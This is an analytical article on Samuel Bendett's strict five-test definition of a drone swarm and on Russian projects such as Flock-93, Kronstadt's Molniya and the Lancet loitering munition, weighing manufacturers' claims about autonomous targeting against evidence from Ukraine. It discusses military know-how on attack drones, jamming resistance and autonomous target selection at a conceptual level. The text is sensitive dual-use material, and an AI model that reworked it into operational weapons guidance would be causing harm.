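# Samuel Bendett on Russian drone swarms and cooperative autonomy

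## What Bendett means by a drone swarm

Samuel Bendett is an American analyst of Russian military robotics and artificial intelligence. In the strict sense he uses, a drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that fly themselves, share what they find and adjust their attack together as it happens. Russian officers, academics and arms makers were discussing robotic swarms by 2017. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have attacked with groups of drones, though whether any of these groups counts as a swarm depends on how the term is defined.

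Bendett is an adviser in the Russia Studies Program at CNA, a US research organisation. He also holds posts at two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), according to CNAS's *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026). He previously worked at the National Defense University and is a native Russian speaker, according to CNA's *Samuel Bendett*. Nearly all his evidence is in Russian. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), a long survey of the field, draws on laws, official statements, manufacturers' product information, military journals and conference proceedings, and its military chapters rely on Russian news reports. The endnotes to Bendett's *Aerial Drones in the Ukraine War* (2023) also cite Telegram, the messaging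 service where Russian volunteers and war commentators post, and the state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti.

These sources are better evidence of what Russians say about their drones than of what the drones can do. Edmonds and colleagues warned that many people who write about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand it. In his CNAS report, *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), Bendett observes that the war had often exposed a wide gap between Russian statements and real capacity. Material has also become scarcer. In *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*, an interview from late 2025, Bendett told Jacobsen that he now has to search widely, sometimes through semi-restricted sources. He said a Russian paper on military AI might spend three-quarters of its length on Western programmes. The Russian Ministry of Defence (MOD) announced a military AI centre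 in 2022, and he has heard nothing of it since. For the V2U, a Russian drone with AI on board, he relies mainly on Ukrainian accounts. He fills some of the gaps by assuming that if Ukraine is pursuing a technology, Russia must be pursuing it too, which is a fair guess about what Russia is attempting but not evidence of whether it has succeeded.

### The basic terms

A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that can circle before it strikes. The Russian Lancet is the best-known example in this war. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Bendett put the range of this class at 15 to 70 kilometres. The Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds under the name Geran, flies much farther, over 1,500 kilometres in some versions.

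Electronic warfare means jamming, deceiving or locating an opponent's radio and navigation signals. Against drones, The Dispatch explains, it usually takes the form of a powerful signal that disrupts the connection between pilot and aircraft. Both armies have looked for ways around this. One is to connect the operator to the drone by fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam. Another is terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The pilot flies the drone by remote control until he sees a target, such as a soldier on a motorcycle, and marks it. The software then stays locked on the target in the camera image and completes the approach. These drones resist jamming because they stop communicating once the lock is on. Bendett stressed at the CSIS event that they are not autonomous, since they still need an operator to direct them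 and approve the target.

In a mesh network, drones relay data and control signals to one another by radio, so a drone beyond its operator's range can still receive commands through another drone. The network only carries messages, so ten drones in a mesh may still need instructions from ten operators.

The last group of terms concerns how several drones act at once:

- **Salvo:** many drones launched at about the same time, whether or not they coordinate in flight.
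- **Group use:** several drones sent on one task under human direction, usually with at least one operator for each.
- **Leader-follower control:** one drone guides the others, and another takes over if the leader is lost. The Russian project Flock-93 is built on this idea.
- **Cooperative autonomy:** the ability of machines to divide and adjust a shared task among themselves without a person directing each one.

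These terms can overlap. "Salvo" describes only the timing of a launch, so a salvo may also count as group use or even a swarm.

### The definition of 2023

Bendett set out his strict definition in the *Fletcher Security Review*, under the heading "Group, swarm, or both?". He had just described how the two armies were using drones together. In one Ukrainian tactic, a quadcopter flashes its lights at night to draw Russian fire, and others, flying dark, strike the positions that the firing reveals. Russia, for its part, was launching groups of Shaheds at Ukrainian infrastructure. Bendett then wrote that mass simultaneous attacks of this sort are not true swarms. His definition contains five separate tests:

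1. Each drone flies autonomously.
2. The drones record data and exchange it with one another.
3. They analyse and identify targets.
4. They correct the attack pattern as they go.
5. They stay in communication with the operators who launched them.

By this standard, he judged, neither side had fielded a swarm at that time.

The fifth test, that operators remain in contact with the swarm, is unusual. Other accounts define a swarm by the absence of people. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS, for example, described to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, drones that coordinate their behaviour "without any human involved". Bendett's test is consistent with his 2025 statement that each member of an autonomous swarm "acts independently of the operator" if contact means supervision rather than piloting. Operators could then receive reports, and perhaps redirect or call off the attack, without steering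 any one drone. Bendett has not specified how much authority they keep, and his definition leaves open whether a person must approve each target.

The tests also differ in how much they exclude. An ordinary piloted drone passes the fifth. A drone on a fixed route minimally passes the first, because nobody is steering it. Image-recognition software may partly meet the third. The second and fourth are much harder to meet without a real swarm, and the fourth is the hardest because the group must change its plan based on what its members learn.

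Bendett emphasised this point more when he spoke to The Cipher Brief in 2025. He said the drones in a swarm need secure communication to report their own condition, their progress towards the target and any movement on the ground, as well as a link to the ground station. When the battlefield changes, he asked, "is the swarm intelligent enough to adapt and then attack?" Troops move and shoot back, unlike an airfield or a forest. He thought that the parts already existed, including the microprocessors and the battlefield data, but that nobody had yet assembled them into a swarm.

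Progress on single drones does not carry over easily to swarms, because drones in a swarm, as Bendett defines it, must communicate. Terminal guidance defeats jamming by removing a single drone's need for a link to its operator, but drones in a swarm still need links to each other to exchange data and correct the attack together.

Writers often compare drone swarms to insects. War on the Rocks, a defence-analysis site, published a thought experiment in which 500 drones organise themselves like a colony of ants or a hive of bees. The comparison illustrates Bendett's second and fourth tests well, since no single ant holds the plan, but it fits the fifth badly because a colony has no operators to report to.

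### What changed after 2021

Bendett had earlier used the word more loosely. In a 2021 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he described swarms as "groups of uncrewed systems working together" to overcome defences, strike several targets at once and confuse the defender. This defines a swarm by what it achieves, so drones flown by separate pilots could qualify even if the drones did not communicate with one another. He accordingly treats "swarm and group use" as one subject, and he applies the word to a 2020 MOD trial whose main feature, as he describes it, was the use of three types of drone to cover different distances.

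The 2023 version defines a swarm by its mechanism. Bendett has not explained the change, but the war is a likely reason. Under the older wording, the Ukrainian decoy raid would have been a swarm attack, and a term that covered so much of the daily fighting could no longer distinguish a new technology. His view of the technical obstacles hardly changed. The 2021 essay already listed algorithms able to guide machines through the uncertainty of combat, and secure communications within the swarm and with its human controllers. These correspond closely to the fourth, second and fifth tests.

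The shift was gradual and perhaps incomplete. Grady (2022), in *Russian Forces Unprepared to Protect against Drones, Lack Adequate Command and Control*, reports that Bendett discussed recent "swarm attacks" by sea and air drones, but the phrase appears in a paraphrase and may not be Bendett's.

Western writers also often use the term loosely. CSIS's *Send In the Swarm*, an American commentary from 2022, used "swarming" for saturating a target with many small strikes, which any large enough salvo can do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists supported the strict usage, arguing that today's formations should not be called swarms because people pre-program or remotely control the drones, which neither communicate with each other nor adapt.

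### "Swarm" and "AI" in Russian usage

At the CSIS event in May 2025, Bendett applied the distinction to Russian statements. He said that "swarm" often means any group of drones, and that "almost always there's at least one operator behind each drone", though one pilot may sometimes direct several. Gregory Allen, who directs the think tank's AI centre and chaired the event, asked whether Russians mean something different by the word from what the US military usually means. Bendett agreed that they do, since they are describing a group of aircraft under human direction.

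Allen added a similar example, which he had learned from Bendett. Seven or eight years earlier, Allen had found machine-translated Russian documents about military uses of AI that alarmed him. Bendett explained that the Russian writers did not necessarily mean machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data and which American officers treat as almost a synonym for AI. They could mean traditional automation that follows rules written in advance. Allen noted that Russia has an incentive to deceive outsiders about its capabilities, but that a reader can also misunderstand an honest statement because Russians and Americans may use the same term differently.

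V. M. Burenok, a reserve major general who headed the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, has made the same complaint. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews his article in the Russian General Staff's journal, which objects to a "fashionable tendency" in the Russian media and military writing to call almost anything that runs on simple algorithms AI. Burenok reserved the term for a computer that can make decisions under serious uncertainty, from incomplete and mixed information, and that can learn and adapt in situations no programmer has foreseen. Fink was a CNA analyst and co-wrote the 2021 survey with Bendett, so her review is not wholly independent of his circle, but Burenok made his complaint independently.

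A Russian announcement of an "AI-controlled swarm" could therefore truthfully refer to several piloted drones with a rule-based autopilot. But whether a system uses AI and whether it is a swarm are separate questions. Bendett's five tests do not include AI, and simple rules can produce real coordination. The Cipher Brief mentions a Hungarian design for 100 drones that fly without a central controller, using algorithms modelled on flocking animals. Evidence that a Russian system lacks machine learning would not by itself prove that its drones cannot cooperate.

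### Ten drones, four arrangements

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the tests, ten drones set out to destroy three trucks at a depot. While the drones are on their way, the defenders shoot one down and one of the trucks drives off.

In the first arrangement, ten pilots each fly one drone and adapt the attack themselves. When they see the truck leave, they agree over the radio who will chase it.

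In the second case, the ten drones follow routes that a crew loaded before launch, as Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes for the Shahed. When the truck leaves, none of the drones changes its route, and the one meant for the truck hits empty ground.

In the third, one person directs all ten drones. Autopilots fly them, and the software may keep them apart and suggest targets, but the person decides which drone replaces the lost one. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* calls this "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation and gives it as the best description of current technology.

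In the fourth case, the drones divide the trucks among themselves. One drone reports that a truck has moved, the group detects that it has lost a drone, and the remaining nine reassign the targets while their operators watch.

| Test | Ten pilots | Ten preset routes | One director | Drones divide the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous flight | No | Yes, on a fixed path | Yes, between commands | Yes |
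| Data exchange among drones | No | No | Possibly, to keep apart | Yes |
| Target identification by drones | No | No | Possibly, with human approval | Yes |
| Joint adjustment by drones | No | No | No | Yes |
| Contact with operators | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, while the link holds |
| Name | Group use | Salvo | Group use | Swarm |

The third arrangement is the easiest to mistake for a swarm, since it needs only one person and may pass four of the five tests. In the fourth, if jamming cuts the link to the operators but the drones can still reach one another, they keep their cooperative autonomy but are no longer a swarm on a literal reading of Bendett's definition.

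From the depot, the four attacks could look much alike, with ten drones arriving close together in each. Video of the strike would seldom show which arrangement was used. An investigator would need the radio traffic, the software from a recovered drone or a count of the operators.

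## Flock-93 and the Russian swarm projects before 2022

In late October 2019, researchers from the Zhukovsky academy, Russia's oldest air force academy, presented a plan for Staya-93 (Flock-93), a swarm of more than 100 armed drones, at Interpolitex, a security exhibition in Moscow. According to C4ISRNET (2019), an American military technology site, their two partners were Autonomous Aerospace Systems – GeoService, a company in Krasnoyarsk, and Kronstadt (also spelled Kronshtadt), the St Petersburg firm behind the Orion military drone. The exhibit was a concept, and nobody claimed to have flown it.

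Each drone was to be a flying wing, an aircraft without a separate fuselage or tail, able to take off and land vertically. It would have a range of about 95 miles (150 kilometres) and carry 5.5 pounds (2.5 kilograms) of explosive. A single-camera vision system would guide it to within inches of its target. A hundred drones would carry 550 pounds of explosive, roughly the weight of one medium aircraft bomb, but could strike many separate points. They were meant to attack convoys of trucks and lightly armoured vehicles, which a 5.5-pound charge can destroy. Vertical take-off would let soldiers launch the drones from anywhere they could reach on foot, but it also posed a serious design problem. C4ISRNET doubted that anyone could easily fit lifting rotors into a flying wing cheap enough to build in such numbers.

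The Polish aviation press gave the project a more ambitious purpose. Altair's *Rosyjski rój uderzeniowych bsl* (2019) describes drones weighing up to 10 kilograms, with explosive making up a quarter of the weight, and names enemy air defences as the first target. The swarm would attack in two waves, the first disabling radars and command posts with an electromagnetic pulse and the second striking with explosives. The two accounts nearly match on range and payload, but a supply convoy and an air defence battery are very different targets, so the developers may not have settled on a mission. They also had not explained whether the drones would drop their charges or crash into the target. Trevithick (2019), in *Russian Drone “Strike Groups” Jammed And Bombed Air Defenses During Huge Exercise*, thought crashing was much more likely.

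### How the leader-follower rule works

The academy described only one group behaviour in any detail, a rule for replacing the leader. If the lead drone is shot down or otherwise lost, one of the drones following it takes over its functions. The group repeats this "until the loss of the last two devices".

In a group of five, for example, drone 1 would lead the other four towards a convoy. If ground fire destroyed drone 1, drone 2 would take over. If drone 2 then crashed, drone 3 would lead, and so on until only one drone was left. The numerical order is only for illustration, because the academy did not explain how the group would pick a successor.

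For this rule to work, the followers must notice that the leader has gone and all accept the same replacement, which must already hold the leader's route and target data. Jamming makes each step harder. If it hides a surviving leader from half the group, that half may appoint a second one. The developers evidently had jamming in mind, since Altair reports that the drones were to exchange data through optical and laser devices instead of radio. A radio jammer cannot block a laser beam, but the drones would need a clear line of sight to one another.

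The rule does little beyond protecting the group against the loss of its leader. If the defenders hit drone 4 first, drone 1 still leads, so no handover takes place, and the rule does not determine whether another drone should attack the truck that drone 4 was heading for. It also does not specify who assigned that truck to drone 4.

People were to make at least some of these choices. C4ISRNET reported that the drones would navigate by coordinates plotted in advance, under direction from crewed aircraft or ground stations. Altair names the A-50, a Russian airborne radar and command aircraft, as one possible control post, and describes the drones as highly autonomous only after launch and after someone has indicated a target. Neither account explains who would divide a column of 20 trucks among 100 drones. It could be the operator, the lead drone or the drones together, and only the last would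 be cooperative autonomy. Drones could replace their leader and still carry out an attack that a person had fixed before launch, whereas Bendett's strict definition requires them to correct the attack itself. Trevithick therefore read too much into the rule for replacing the leader in taking it as a plan for "a true autonomous swarm".

### What Bendett made of it in 2019

Bendett told C4ISRNET that the developers were specialists used to experimenting and that they were thinking about the long term. He thought their confidence came from Syria, Russia's most important recent military experience. Russian officers had concluded from it that a drone swarm could do serious damage, and they expected it to work against both terrorists and technologically advanced opponents.

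Altair traces Flock-93 to the January 2018 attack by improvised drones on Russia's Hmeimim air base in Syria. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* describes those drones as a loose formation whose members could not cooperate, so they were not a swarm either. It also notes that the Russian general who briefed the press avoided the word. The Russians learned from the attack what it is like to face several cheap drones at once, but they could not learn from it how to make drones work together.

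"Russia has not demonstrated a UAV [unmanned aerial vehicle] swarm in action yet," Bendett said. He called the promise of dozens of drones "an interesting one" because Russia had not publicly worked with anything like that number. The experiments C4ISRNET knew of had involved only a handful.

Other commentators were already discussing the effects of Flock-93, although the weapon did not exist. Altair cites a Russian general, Vladimir Popov, who held that no current defence could destroy all 100 drones, and the American writer Kyle Mizokami, who estimated that a tenth would get past a planned laser defence. Those ten drones would carry 25 kilograms of explosive in total, enough to wreck radars or parked fighters. Both men assumed that 100 drones would arrive together and in working order, which Russia had not yet shown it could achieve.

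In November 2019 the newspaper *Izvestia*, citing anonymous defence officials, reported that the Russian army had practised with drone "strike groups" at Tsentr-2019, a large exercise that September. According to Trevithick's summary of the report, Orlan-10 drones with cameras and jamming equipment found the targets, and armed drones then carried out mock attacks. He doubted the claim that the armed drones carried guided missiles, since an Orlan-10 weighs only about 33 pounds at take-off. The report describes group use, in which drones with different equipment had different tasks, but gives no sign that the drones divided the tasks themselves.

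### The projects in "Strength in Numbers"

Eighteen months after Interpolitex, Bendett's *Strength in Numbers* (2021) surveyed Russian work on swarms in the air, on land and at sea. He used "swarm" in his earlier, looser sense. The projects he listed had reached very different stages.

| Project | What existed by April 2021 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| MOD robotics conference, 2017 | Debate among officers, academics and industry | Idea |
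| Trials at the ERA technopolis, 2018 | Trials with groups of aerial drones | Test |
| Three-drone trial, 2020 | One exercise with drones already in service | Test |
| Flock-93 | Research on links between leader and followers | Idea |
| Kronstadt's Molniya | A company concept | Idea |
| Okhotnik and Altius heavy drones | Aircraft that had flown, with a swarm role planned | Idea, as a swarm |
| Marker ground robot | A test bed for controlling ground and air robots together | Test |
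| Kungas ground robots | A mixed group of vehicles under MOD evaluation | Idea, as a swarm |
| Udar ground robot | A vehicle meant to work with other robots | Idea, as a swarm |
| Uran-9 ground robots | A first unit of 20 vehicles being set up | Entering service, but not as a swarm |
| Arctic underwater microbots | A design project | Idea |

The ERA technopolis, a military research campus on the Black Sea, worked on the 2018 trials with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. According to Mind Matters' *Russia Is Systematically Copying U.S. Military AI Robotics* (2020), Bendett said in an October 2020 podcast that ERA students had recently tested several swarm applications with the foundation's money. He did not give the number of drones or describe what they did together, so these trials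 show that the research continued but not how far it had progressed.

Much more is known about the 2020 trial, which took place in September at the Kapustin Yar range during the Kavkaz-2020 exercise and combined the Forpost, Orlan-10 and Eleron-3 drones. Bendett's later chapter for Chatham House, a London think tank, gives their ranges as 250, 120 and 30 kilometres, so each type could watch a different depth of the battlefield. New Defence Order. Strategy's *Swarm of drones used in Kavkaz 2020 exercise* (2020) calls them a swarm in its headline, but the MOD statement it quotes describes "a combined group of unmanned aerial vehicles". The drones were used mainly to find targets and help adjust fire on them. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s Armed Forces Test UAV Swarm Tactics in Kavkaz 2020* (2020) concluded that they were used for reconnaissance, not strikes.

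Western analysts disagreed about what the trial showed. Modern War Institute's *Swarms over Kavkaz* (2020), by the defence consultant Joe Varner, argued that the exercise had shown for the first time that Russia could wage mass drone warfare against NATO. Hambling (2020), in *Russia Uses ‘Swarm Of Drones’ In Military Exercise For The First Time* (excerpted in Mind Matters), called it a step change in Russian drone operations but not a true swarm. Hambling's reading fits the evidence better, because the MOD did not describe the drones coordinating their own actions, and three crews reporting to one artillery headquarters could have produced the same result. Bendett called the trial the MOD's "first aerial swarm trial" and expected the Russian military to adopt the concept. That was a reasonable prediction about using several types of reconnaissance drone together, since all three types in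 the trial were already in service.

The ground projects were further from cooperative autonomy than the list suggests. The Uran-9 was closest to regular service, but its operator controls it from up to four kilometres away, and it had failures in movement, communications and firing when Russia tried it in Syria. Bendett thought the new unit might use its vehicles in a coordinated group attack and pass their data to other forces for follow-on strikes. The Marker was more relevant to swarms because its developers were using it to study how a ground robot could work with several aerial drones. At sea, Bendett also counted Iceberg, an Arctic exploration project with crewed and uncrewed vessels, which his Chatham House chapter describes as civilian.

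### Kronstadt's Grom and Molniya

As proposed by Kronstadt, the Molniya ("Lightning") came closer to a real swarm than anything else in the essay. It was to be a group of small, stealthy, jet-powered drones launched from other aircraft. In March 2021 a company representative told TASS that the Grom ("Thunder"), a planned seven-tonne combat drone, would be able to control ten of them. Some would scout and return, while others would be destroyed in strikes. They would also act as decoys, jam radars and open a path through air defences for crewed aircraft.

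Kronstadt claimed that the Molniya drones would constantly exchange data, that any of them could take over as leader, and that AI would let the group complete its task without constant contact with the carrier aircraft. It also said that each drone's assignment could change in flight, which goes beyond the Flock-93 rule of replacing only the leader. But the company did not specify whether the drones, the Grom or a person on the ground would change the assignments, so it is unclear whether this would be cooperative autonomy. An analyst at the consultancy GlobalData, quoted by Airforce Technology, noted that a ground station would control the Grom and asked whether a person would still approve strikes.

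The manufacturer made these statements about an aircraft it had not built, so Bendett's Chatham House table lists the Molniya as a "UAV swarm concept" with its range "to be determined".

### The obstacles and the forecast

In his Modern War Institute essay, Bendett identified two technical obstacles, combat algorithms and secure communications. He gave the algorithms particular weight, writing that success with them would largely determine whether a swarm could operate as the MOD imagined. He also pointed to a shortage of key microelectronics and a reliance on imported technology, and noted that the MOD still had to work out how swarms would fit into its existing forces.

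Later research supports his concerns about imports and integration with existing forces. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Military Drones* (2023) found that Russia had built its drone industry on electronics, engines and industrial equipment from Europe, the United States, Israel and Japan, and that it lost significant parts of these supply chains after the 2022 invasion. It also found that by 2022 the Russian military had not solved the basic problem of fitting drones into its branches and doctrine. Swarms were therefore unlikely to be integrated quickly.

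Despite these obstacles, Bendett's forecast was fairly bold. He opened the essay by calling some of the projects "close to reality" and likely to be available against Moscow's opponents in the near future. He closed it with a weaker claim, that Russian military swarms "may soon see the light of day", which is hard to prove wrong because of the word "may". The projects he described gave limited support to the opening prediction. They showed that many Russian institutions wanted swarms and were paying for research, but the essay contains no example of a Russian group of drones that had changed its own plan during an attack.

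Bendett was more cautious elsewhere that year. Ten days after the essay, Freedberg (2021), in *Inside Russia's Robot Army*, reported Bendett's view that Russian military robots faced many of the same technical and policy problems as American ones, on a much tighter budget. That autumn, in the Chatham House chapter, he wrote that success was not "a foregone conclusion" because the industry was struggling with microelectronics and engines.

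### What became of Flock-93 and the Molniya

The Grom never got far enough to test the swarm idea. Kronstadt showed a full-scale mock-up in August 2021. A year later the company was still working on a preliminary design under a state contract, according to Air Recognition's *Kronstadt Company signs state contract for preliminary design of Grom UAV* (2022), and was still promising that the aircraft would control ten Molniya drones. In August 2024 it exhibited another mock-up with a completely different shape. Morris (2024), in *Army-2024*, lists the new system's parts as the aircraft, its weapons and a ground control station, and does not include the Molniya. The War Zone's *Russia’s Aspirational Grom Combat Drone’s Design Totally Changes, Ditches Stealth For Speed* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether Kronstadt had kept the swarm plan, and that there was no sign Russia was close to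 developing such technology or had ordered the Grom.

Kronstadt was in financial trouble by then or soon after. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s drone giant Kronshtadt faces bankruptcy as sanctions and strikes bite* (2025) reported that the company had lost a key investor and that creditors and others had filed 40 lawsuits against it in three months, for a total of 626 million roubles (about $7.8 million).

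There is no public record of a test flight by Kronstadt's Molniya. Reports of "Molniya" drones in Ukraine refer to a different aircraft, a cheap fixed-wing model that appeared during the war, so they are not evidence that Kronstadt's jet-powered swarm entered service. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian forces using versions of the cheaper aircraft to carry other drones towards the front.

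There is even less public information about Flock-93. In its last known mention, an April 2021 essay, Bendett wrote that the academy was still working on communication between leader and followers under heavy countermeasures. No prototype, flight test or delivery is publicly known. The project may have ended, continued in secret or contributed to other work. Kronstadt was a partner in Flock-93, and the company's plans for the Molniya again included interchangeable leaders, but no source establishes that one project grew out of the other.

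## Group attacks in Ukraine and the Lancet

There is no sign that any pre-war Russian swarm project reached the front in Ukraine. Soldiers on both sides had cheaper drones and a growing number of pilots, and they worked out how to use several aircraft in one attack. In the *Fletcher Security Review* in 2023, Bendett described four ways of doing this. People make the main decisions in all four, either during the attack or before launch.

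### Four kinds of group attack

In the first, a reconnaissance drone finds a target and guides a loitering munition to it. The crews on the ground or their commanders decide which targets to hit. *Anduril's New Drone Killer Is Locked on to AI-Powered Warfare* (Knight, 2023) reports Bendett's later description of a complete "kill chain", in which both armies find targets with disposable consumer drones and attack them with one-way drones.

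The second is the Ukrainian decoy raid, in which a lit quadcopter draws fire so that other drones can strike the gunners. Bendett took the example from a Russian Telegram channel. The raid looks more like a swarm than the other methods because the attackers cannot know their exact targets until the shooting starts. But Bendett mentions no exchange of data between the drones. Presumably the pilots see the gunfire on their screens and choose where to strike.

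Russian units were also sending small commercial drones ahead to find Ukrainian jammers before risking their larger, more expensive combat quadcopters. People used what the small drones found to decide when and where to send the larger ones.

For salvos of the Shahed drones Bendett described in 2023, planners chose the targets before launch. That may not hold for every later model, because CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* found that Russia changes the drone's navigation, communications and tactics within weeks.

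Bendett does not count such salvos as swarms, because drones launched together do not necessarily work together in flight. He pointed out that a single Shahed can cause significant damage if it gets through the air defences, so Russia can improve its chances by sending more. He said at the CSIS event that by May 2025 Russia could launch several hundred at once, alongside missiles.

According to Ukrainian air force estimates reported by OSW, a Warsaw research institute, Russia used 1,017 drones, 715 of them Shaheds, in the week of 13 to 20 January 2026. Ukraine claimed to have destroyed 807. By that count, about one in five were not destroyed, though not all of those will have hit anything. If the defenders can stop only a limited number, a bigger salvo gets more drones through even if the drones don't communicate with each other.

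### How a Lancet strike works

The Lancet normally strikes targets found by a separate scout drone, but its maker has claimed that it can do much more. ZALA, a subsidiary of the Russian arms company Kalashnikov, unveiled it in 2019. It appeared at the front in larger numbers only in late 2022, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023). Bendett suggested that this was because the Russian MOD had not expected massive Ukrainian resistance and may have ordered too few (Hambling, *Russian Videos Reveal New Details Of Its Loitering Munitions*, 2022). He told the Kyiv Independent that the Lancet was "a relatively capable system that keeps getting improved". He also noted that, at an estimated $30,000 to $35,000, it was far cheaper than higher-end drones and missiles (Horton and Korolchuk, *Russia ramps up drone, guided bomb attacks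 to thwart counteroffensive*, 2023).

A strike begins with a reconnaissance drone, such as an Orlan-10, which finds the target and transmits its coordinates. A crew of two then launches the Lancet from a catapult, according to Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. A ground operator controls the Lancet, using the camera in its nose to identify the target and guide the attack, and the reconnaissance drone films the result.

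The MOD has described the same sequence. In TASS's *Ukrainian howitzer Bogdana destroyed by Lancet munition in Sumy Region*, air reconnaissance detects a moving howitzer, someone analyses the data and decides to strike, and the Lancet attacks only after that.

This division of work was still in use in January 2026, when a Lancet hit a Gepard, a German-made tracked anti-aircraft gun, in the Kharkiv region after a ZALA Z-16 reconnaissance drone supplied the coordinates, according to Ruzic (2026) in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*. Ruzic writes that the Lancet destroyed the gun, but the public evidence he cites for the strike is Russian: Ministry of Defence footage that the newspaper *Izvestia* carried on 11 January and a notice from ZALA the next day.

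The Russian sources are more persuasive about the scout's role than about the damage. ZALA advertises the Lancet's onboard intelligence and has an incentive to credit it, yet its bulletin for that month called integration with the Z-16 the core of the Lancet's success (ZALA, 2026). Ruzic also asserts that Russian target-selection algorithms work without meaningful human review, but he cites no source, and the Gepard strike does not show it.

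Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 per cent for the Lancet by mid-2024, when open-source trackers had counted roughly 2,800 strikes. One tracker, the Russian forum LostArmour, relies on videos that its users collect, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Strikes May Have Hindered Lancet Drone Production*. A filmed hit may not destroy the target. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) cites a RUSI report of several Lancet hits that failed to damage artillery. One Ukrainian officer had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times, although it still worked.

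### The claims for Product 53

On 16 July 2023 the state television channel Russia-1 broadcast a tour of ZALA's factory, which occupies a former shopping centre. MEMRI's *Russian TV Report About 'Lancet' Kamikaze Drones* (2023) gives an English transcript. The reporter, Alexander Rogatkin, presented the next Lancet, Product 53 (Izdeliye-53), as an exclusive and said he could not show all of it because of secrecy.

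Rogatkin said that ZALA had designed Product 53 for group strikes. A launcher for several drones would replace the catapult, and he asked viewers to imagine 20 or more such launchers firing together. By themselves, these launchers would only make salvos easier to fire.

He went much further on communication, claiming that a neural network would join the munitions into a single unit. If one found a group of targets, all the others would receive that information, and each would select a target that suited its warhead. He added that ZALA had already worked out this technology on the previous generation of Lancets.

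ZALA's chief designer, Alexander Zakharov, then said that the company had experimented with fully automatic use in combat, "without human participation". When Rogatkin asked whether the drone had taken off and found its target by itself, Zakharov gave a more limited description, in which a person gives the command, defines the area of attack and can restrict the drone to armoured vehicles, for example. He said the software also ranks targets by cost, so a Lancet that sees both a tank and a radar will attack the radar. Zakharov did not regard this as AI, which he dismissed as a set of algorithms and decision rules.

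The Kyiv Independent attributes the automatic tests to Product 53, but in the transcript Zakharov is following up a remark about earlier Lancets. In the broadcast, the reporter describes munitions sharing their targets, while Zakharov describes how one munition chooses its target. The Kyiv Independent attributes the swarm claims to ZALA as well. It also notes that the broadcast showed Product 53 flying only in animation, apart from a blurry shot of a launch.

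Zakharov's ranking rule would not by itself produce a coordinated attack. If ten Lancets over the same field all rank a radar above a tank, all ten will dive at the radar unless they can assign it to just one of them. Rogatkin implied that they could, but neither man explained how. Zakharov also declined to say whether Product 53 would have a secure communication channel or none. The munitions would need a channel to share target data. If they had one and operators stayed in contact, a weapon that worked as Rogatkin described would come close to a swarm in Bendett's strict sense.

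### What observers saw from October 2023

On 21 October 2023, Russian Telegram channels published a video that they said showed the first use of Product 53. In it, a munition dives at a Czech-made Vampire rocket launcher, and a box appears around the vehicle with the words "Target locked".

News reports soon treated the claim as settled. Ivashkiv (2023), in *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets*, cited the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, as saying that Russian forces had started using the drone that day, though not widely. Rubryka's *ISW*, which also summarized the assessment, added that Russian sources spoke of tests for "mass synchronized swarm strikes". But Faragasso, citing the institute's assessment of 28 October, wrote that nobody had found evidence of actual use. On 3 November a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said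 there was no evidence of mass use, although Russia was using improved Lancets.

The munition in the video was probably an ordinary Lancet rather than Product 53, as Defence Blog judged in *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone*. The ordinary Lancet has two X-shaped sets of wings of equal length, while Product 53 has only one set. ZALA may therefore have added the lock to its existing model through a software update. Defence Blog also noticed that the operator first held the rocket launcher inside a large frame, and that the green border marking the lock appeared only afterwards. This suggests that a person found the launcher and the software then tracked it, which is terminal guidance. The video gives no evidence of munitions working together.

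Product 53 remained hard to find. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Zala's Lancet Drone Evolved Again With Upgraded Warhead* names Products 51 and 52 as the two main versions in Ukraine and does not include Product 53.

The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports glitches in the Lancet's target lock in late 2023 and early 2024. It cites footage from late January 2024 in which a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle and then swerves away at the last minute. SOFX's *Advancements in Autonomous Warfare Show Russian Kamikaze Drone Targeting with AI* describes another case, in which the lock jumped from a vehicle to a pile of debris.

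In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that the box and the "Target locked" message had disappeared from about two weeks of new Lancet videos. He concluded that ZALA had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Bendett said of this analysis, "I think it's accurate," in Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, also found it convincing but doubted that independent confirmation was possible. Video alone cannot show whether the software is steering the drone or only highlighting the target for its operator. ZALA could also have removed the box from the display but kept the function.

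Bendett told Breaking Defense that the idea was technically possible but needed a lot of testing, and that both sides would expand its use once they got it right. Later evidence partly supports him. SOFX describes newer footage in which the software appears to identify vehicle types, distinguishing a self-propelled gun from a Leopard 2 tank, although scout drones still spot the targets first. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update July 25, 2025* (2025) found that Russian developers had recently added machine learning and longer range to the Lancet, but that Russia had yet to scale up its use on the battlefield.

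### What Bendett has said about Lancet autonomy

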